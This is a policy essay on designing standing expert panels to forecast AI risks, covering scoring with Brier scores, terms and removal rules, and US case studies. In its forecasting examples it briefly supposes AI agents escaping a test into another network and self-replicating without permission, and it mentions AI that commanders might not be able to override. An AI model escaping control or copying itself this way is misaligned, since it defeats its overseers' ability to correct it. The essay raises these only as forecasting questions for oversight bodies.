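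The EU's alert gives members much less reason to distort their judgment, because it only requires the AI Office to make a decision. A member who thinks a danger is only 10% likely can vote for an alert without forcing a company to withdraw anything. But members may still vote as though they were judging the company, especially if they know that the next steps could be severe. Under the act, they need only "reason to suspect" a risk and don't have to give a probability. If each alert included one, the AI Office could tell a 10% suspicion from a 90% one, and members would have less need to hold back until they were sure.

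Alerts that are easy to send also have a drawback. If the panel sent ten a year and the AI Office closed nine, its staff would probably read the next one less carefully, and a company could cite those nine when objecting to it.

A legislature that wants stronger automatic consequences can increase them in steps. The law might require the company to hand over its test results at an estimate of 3%, require an outside evaluation at 10%, and suspend sales at 30% until the company fixes the problem. A panel member who raised her estimate from 9% to 11% would then trigger an outside evaluation, which would produce evidence about whether she was right.

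## What changes when the panel is permanent

A temporary panel usually dissolves before anyone can tell whether its estimate was right, and its members can't revise the estimate when the evidence changes. A standing panel's members can check their old estimates and correct them. But people who work for a permanent body have a reason to keep finding the danger that justifies it, and over the years they may grow close to the people whose work they assess.

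### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Suppose a panel reports that the best AI models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and that governments should be ready before models reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. If task length doubles every four months, models will reach 160 hours in about 13 months, and if it doubles every seven months, in about 23. If the panel reports every two years, the whole increase could therefore happen between two reports.

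| Time between reports | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |

Setting up a panel also takes time. The UN's AI panel published its first findings about ten months after the General Assembly created it, and the EU appointed its experts nearly two years after passing its AI Act. A government that appointed a new temporary panel for each report would face a similar delay every time.

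Some parts of a threat change more slowly. Hospitals replace their computers over many years, so a panel might update its estimate of AI capabilities every three months and its estimate of hospitals' vulnerability once a year. The trend in task length could also slow, and testers already struggle to measure the longest tasks.

One reason to make a panel permanent is that it takes many forecasts, over several years, to find out whether its estimates are any good. The need to update stale estimates is a weaker reason, because a panel with a three-year term could also report frequently.

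### Scoring a panel's forecasts

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The table scores two imaginary panels that made the same five forecasts for the coming year.

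| Event | Happened? | First panel | Squared gap | Second panel | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to close a large hospital for a day | No | 70% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| A public model completes 100-hour software tasks half the time | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Somebody steals a complete frontier model | No | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| AI agents break out of a test into another company's network | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.49 |
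| An AI-written computer worm reaches ten countries | No | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Average** | **40%** | **60%** | **0.22** | **24%** | **0.22** |

Both panels have a Brier score of 0.22, barely better than answering 50% every time. The first panel's average forecast was 60% but only 40% of the events happened, so it overstated the risk by 20 points. The second understated it by 16. A reviewer needs this gap as well as the Brier score, which measures the size of the errors but not their direction. A forecast that is too high overstates the risk here because every event in the table is bad news. If a panel also forecasts good news, such as how likely hospitals are to replace their oldest systems, the reviewer has to reverse the sign for those questions.

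The Brier score also gives members a reason to be honest. If a panel believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, its average score will be

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only if the panel reports what it believes, but the penalty for a small distortion is tiny. A panel that raises a 3% estimate to 10% "to be safe" adds an average of 0.0049 to its score on that question, which nobody would notice in a single year.

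A panel can also improve its score by choosing easy questions to answer. An outsider should therefore write at least some of the questions, and the reviewer should compare the panel's score with the score a simple rule would get, such as extending the current trend.

Repeated reporting doesn't by itself correct a panel's bias toward overstating or understating threats. American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet forces year after year, and the CIA's 1989 review found that they had kept overestimating for over a decade. Someone has to compare past estimates with outcomes while the people who made them can still change their methods.

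### How many forecasts it takes to find a lean

Five forecasts are far too few to show that the first panel is alarmist. Even if its probabilities were exactly right, there would be a 31% chance that two or fewer of the five events happened.

For forecasts near 50%, a reviewer needs roughly 2 divided by the square of the lean in independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the lean at the usual 5% significance level. A lean of 20 points takes about 50 forecasts (2/0.2²), a lean of 10 points about 200, and a lean of 5 points about 800. A panel that made 20 forecasts a year could learn about a 20-point lean in two and a half years, but would need ten years for a 10-point lean.

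Forecasts about AI aren't independent of one another, as the experts' shared mistakes in the 2022 forecasting tournament showed. If 50 forecasts had errors with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as eight or nine independent forecasts (50 ÷ 5.9). Adding hundreds more questions of the same kind would never raise that equivalent above ten. Questions about different subjects and different years help more, and only a panel that lasts for years can ask them.

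### Dangers too rare to score

Catastrophes are even harder to score, because a panel may never see one. If a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% a year and is right, it would take 59 years for the chance of having seen none to fall below 5%. By then the panel's members would be dead or retired, and the AI systems they had assessed would be obsolete.

A panel can instead forecast nearer events that should be more common if the catastrophe is on its way. For example, members might put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within ten years at 2%, and choose as an indicator whether an AI agent will copy itself to an outside computer without permission in the next year. They think this has a 40% chance if the world is heading for the catastrophe and a 10% chance if it isn't. Together, these estimates give the indicator a probability of about 11%, which a reviewer can score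 with the panel's other forecasts a year later. If an agent does copy itself, the panel should raise its estimate of the catastrophe to about 7.5%. If none does, it should lower the estimate to about 1.3%.

Publishing these figures in advance makes it harder for members to explain away an inconvenient result. But a reviewer can check only the 11%, not the assumed link between the indicator and the catastrophe. The 2022 tournament suggested that being good at near-term questions may not help much in estimating that link.

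### The US-China commission

The first objection to permanent panels is that a body founded to find a danger will keep finding it. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report every year on how the economic relationship with China affects American security. Each party's leader in each chamber appoints three of the 12 members, who serve two-year terms. The commission published its first report in 2002.

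Under the commission's mandate, members who found that trade with China posed little danger would have trouble explaining why Congress needed another report the next year. But congressional leaders didn't appoint only people worried about China. William Reinsch, who headed a foreign trade association, dissented from the first report because he thought it too alarmist, and he stayed on the commission for about 15 years.

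In November 2024 the commissioners made pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task, their top recommendation. According to The Washington Times (2024), they wanted Congress both to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data centre companies. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government developed AGI first.

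Kuiken's statement is about the size of the harm if China wins the race. The recommendation gave no probability that China would win, or even that its government was trying to. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report offered little evidence of a Chinese government effort to race to AGI. The commissioners had a stronger case about China's capability. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one on many tests, which surprised many people in Washington. But a private company's success is weak evidence about the government's aims.

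Because the commission's subject was China, it also had little reason to compare the danger of losing an AI race with the danger of losing control of AI. A race could make loss of control more likely, whoever won, if it led American companies to skip safety tests. A panel on AI would have to consider both dangers.

None of this proves that permanence made the commissioners alarmist. China's economy and armed forces have grown enormously since 2002, so honest observers might well have warned about them every year. The commissioners rarely gave probabilities that anyone could score, so a reader can't tell whether their repeated warnings were exaggerated or accurate.

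### JASON and its sponsors

JASON, a group of scientists who have advised American defence and intelligence agencies since 1960, is a better test of whether a permanent panel can stay independent. Most members are university professors with security clearances, who work together for several weeks each summer. The group chooses its own members, so politicians can't fill it with allies, but the members may choose people who think as they do.

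JASON has often given its sponsors unwelcome answers. In a secret study finished in 1967, four members argued against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 2006 the group reviewed research on the plutonium cores of American nuclear warheads and found that most types of core would last at least 100 years, which weakened the case for building a factory to replace them soon.

JASON's sponsors can also easily punish it for being independent. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped sponsoring the group after it refused to accept new members the agency had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the contract but declined to renew it in 2019, saying its needs had changed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, then funded the group so it could continue.

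That November, JASON urged the administration to resume making plutonium cores as quickly as possible. The advice looks biased, because the administration already wanted to do this and had just saved the group from closing. But the scientists also criticised the administration for neglecting research on how plutonium ages, and they could reasonably have become more cautious as the warheads got older. To judge whether the money influenced the advice, an outsider would need to see what new evidence had changed the scientists' minds since 2006.

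JASON's record on AI suggests that a standing body doesn't always lean towards alarm. In a study for the Pentagon published in January 2017, the group reported that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat from AI uninformed at best. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The survey's results came out after JASON's report, so the group can't be faulted for leaving them out. But JASON answers the questions its sponsors bring and had no duty to revisit this one the following year, so an AI panel would need that duty in its mandate.

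An AI panel might grow closer to the people it assesses than JASON has. Its members would probably depend on companies for unreleased models and test records, and might hope to work for them later. Replacing members after a few years limits these ties, but the panel also loses people who have learned which of a company's claims to distrust.

### Terms, removal and end dates

Staggered terms are supposed to stop one government from replacing a whole panel at once. If a 12-member panel has six-year terms and four of them end every two years, a newly elected president who fills the first four seats has to wait two more years to appoint a majority. Term length also matters. A member of the EU's AI panel who wants a second two-year term has a reason not to annoy the European Commission, and a single longer term would remove that reason.

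Staggered terms offer little protection if the appointing official can dismiss members early. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. His department said the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Five months earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating how Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies. The law that creates a panel can make early dismissal harder by allowing removal only for misconduct or neglect, and by having congressional leaders choose the members.

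Giving a permanent body an end date is another way to limit its interest in its own survival. In July 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, proposed a commission of 17 experts on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) reported that the commission would receive $2 million a year for five years and close in 2032, so that Congress could reconsider its usefulness. Julian Jonker, a business ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, worried that it could still be fairly partisan, because the president and both chambers of Congress would fill the seats and one party controls all three.

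To close a permanent panel, opponents must pass a law or cut off its money, but if the panel has an end date, they only have to block its renewal. The date should also leave enough time to judge the panel. At 20 forecasts a year, a panel would make 100 in five years, enough to detect a lean of about 14 points if the forecasts were independent. After two years it would have made only 40, and Congress would decide whether to renew it based mainly on whether it liked the reports.

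### The Houlahan amendment

In June 2026 Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would create a standing US commission on emerging technology. The commission would report every year and have 12 members, as many as the US-China commission, with staggered terms and rules for removing members.

This design meets some of the objections to permanence. Staggered terms would keep experienced members on the commission, and written removal rules would at least make it harder to purge members quietly. An annual report is much better than a single one, though AI could change a great deal between editions. The main gap is that the amendment would not require the commission to score its own record. It could publish annual reports for 20 years without anyone learning whether it tended to overstate or understate threats. A simple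 fix would be for Congress to require each report to begin with the previous year's forecasts and what happened.

The House apparently never voted on the amendment. The House Rules Committee limited substantive amendments to those on its own list. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists more than 300 amendments to the bill, and none is from Houlahan or creates such a commission, although the list skips number 43.

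The House did approve several narrower requests for information, all by voice vote. One would have the defence secretary report on the threat that AI-powered attacks, scams and fraud pose to American military bases and personnel. Another would make tracking China's AI capabilities a priority for the Pentagon's AI chief. A third would have the Pentagon publish unclassified summaries of its twice-yearly reports on its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. All the information Congress would get from these requests would come from the Pentagon itself.

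Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version because of the war in Iran. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. Huber (2026) reported in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* that Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November. Negotiators could therefore, in principle, still add a commission.

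Houlahan may have a better chance next year. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecast that Democrats would win both chambers of Congress by wide margins, and noted their promise of intense oversight of the Pentagon. But a commission that one party creates to watch the other party's administration could look like a partisan attack. Republicans would have less reason to close it later if they helped write its mandate and chose half its members.

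### The Pentagon's committee of officials

By contrast, the previous year's defence bill required the defence secretary to set up the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to DefenseScoop, its chairs are the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, several undersecretaries and the Pentagon's AI chief.

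These officials have advantages that Houlahan's commissioners would lack. They can read the department's secrets without asking another agency, and they can order a change in how the armed services use AI as soon as they agree it is necessary. One of their tasks is to study whether human commanders will be able to override advanced AI systems, and they could stop the department from buying one that commanders couldn't override.

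If the committee warned that humans might not be able to override a system the department had already bought, its members would be criticising their own decision. The undersecretary responsible for buying weapons sits on the committee, as does the department's chief financial officer, who might see immediately what an alarming answer would cost. Staggered terms wouldn't help, because members hold their seats through their jobs and a new president can replace most of the civilians within months.

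The deputy secretary must send Congress the committee's findings by 31 January 2027, ten months after the deadline for setting it up. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow almost sixfold in that time. The officials will therefore have to forecast what AI will do next. If they give probabilities and dates, the congressional defence committees could score the forecasts a year later, even without a standing commission.
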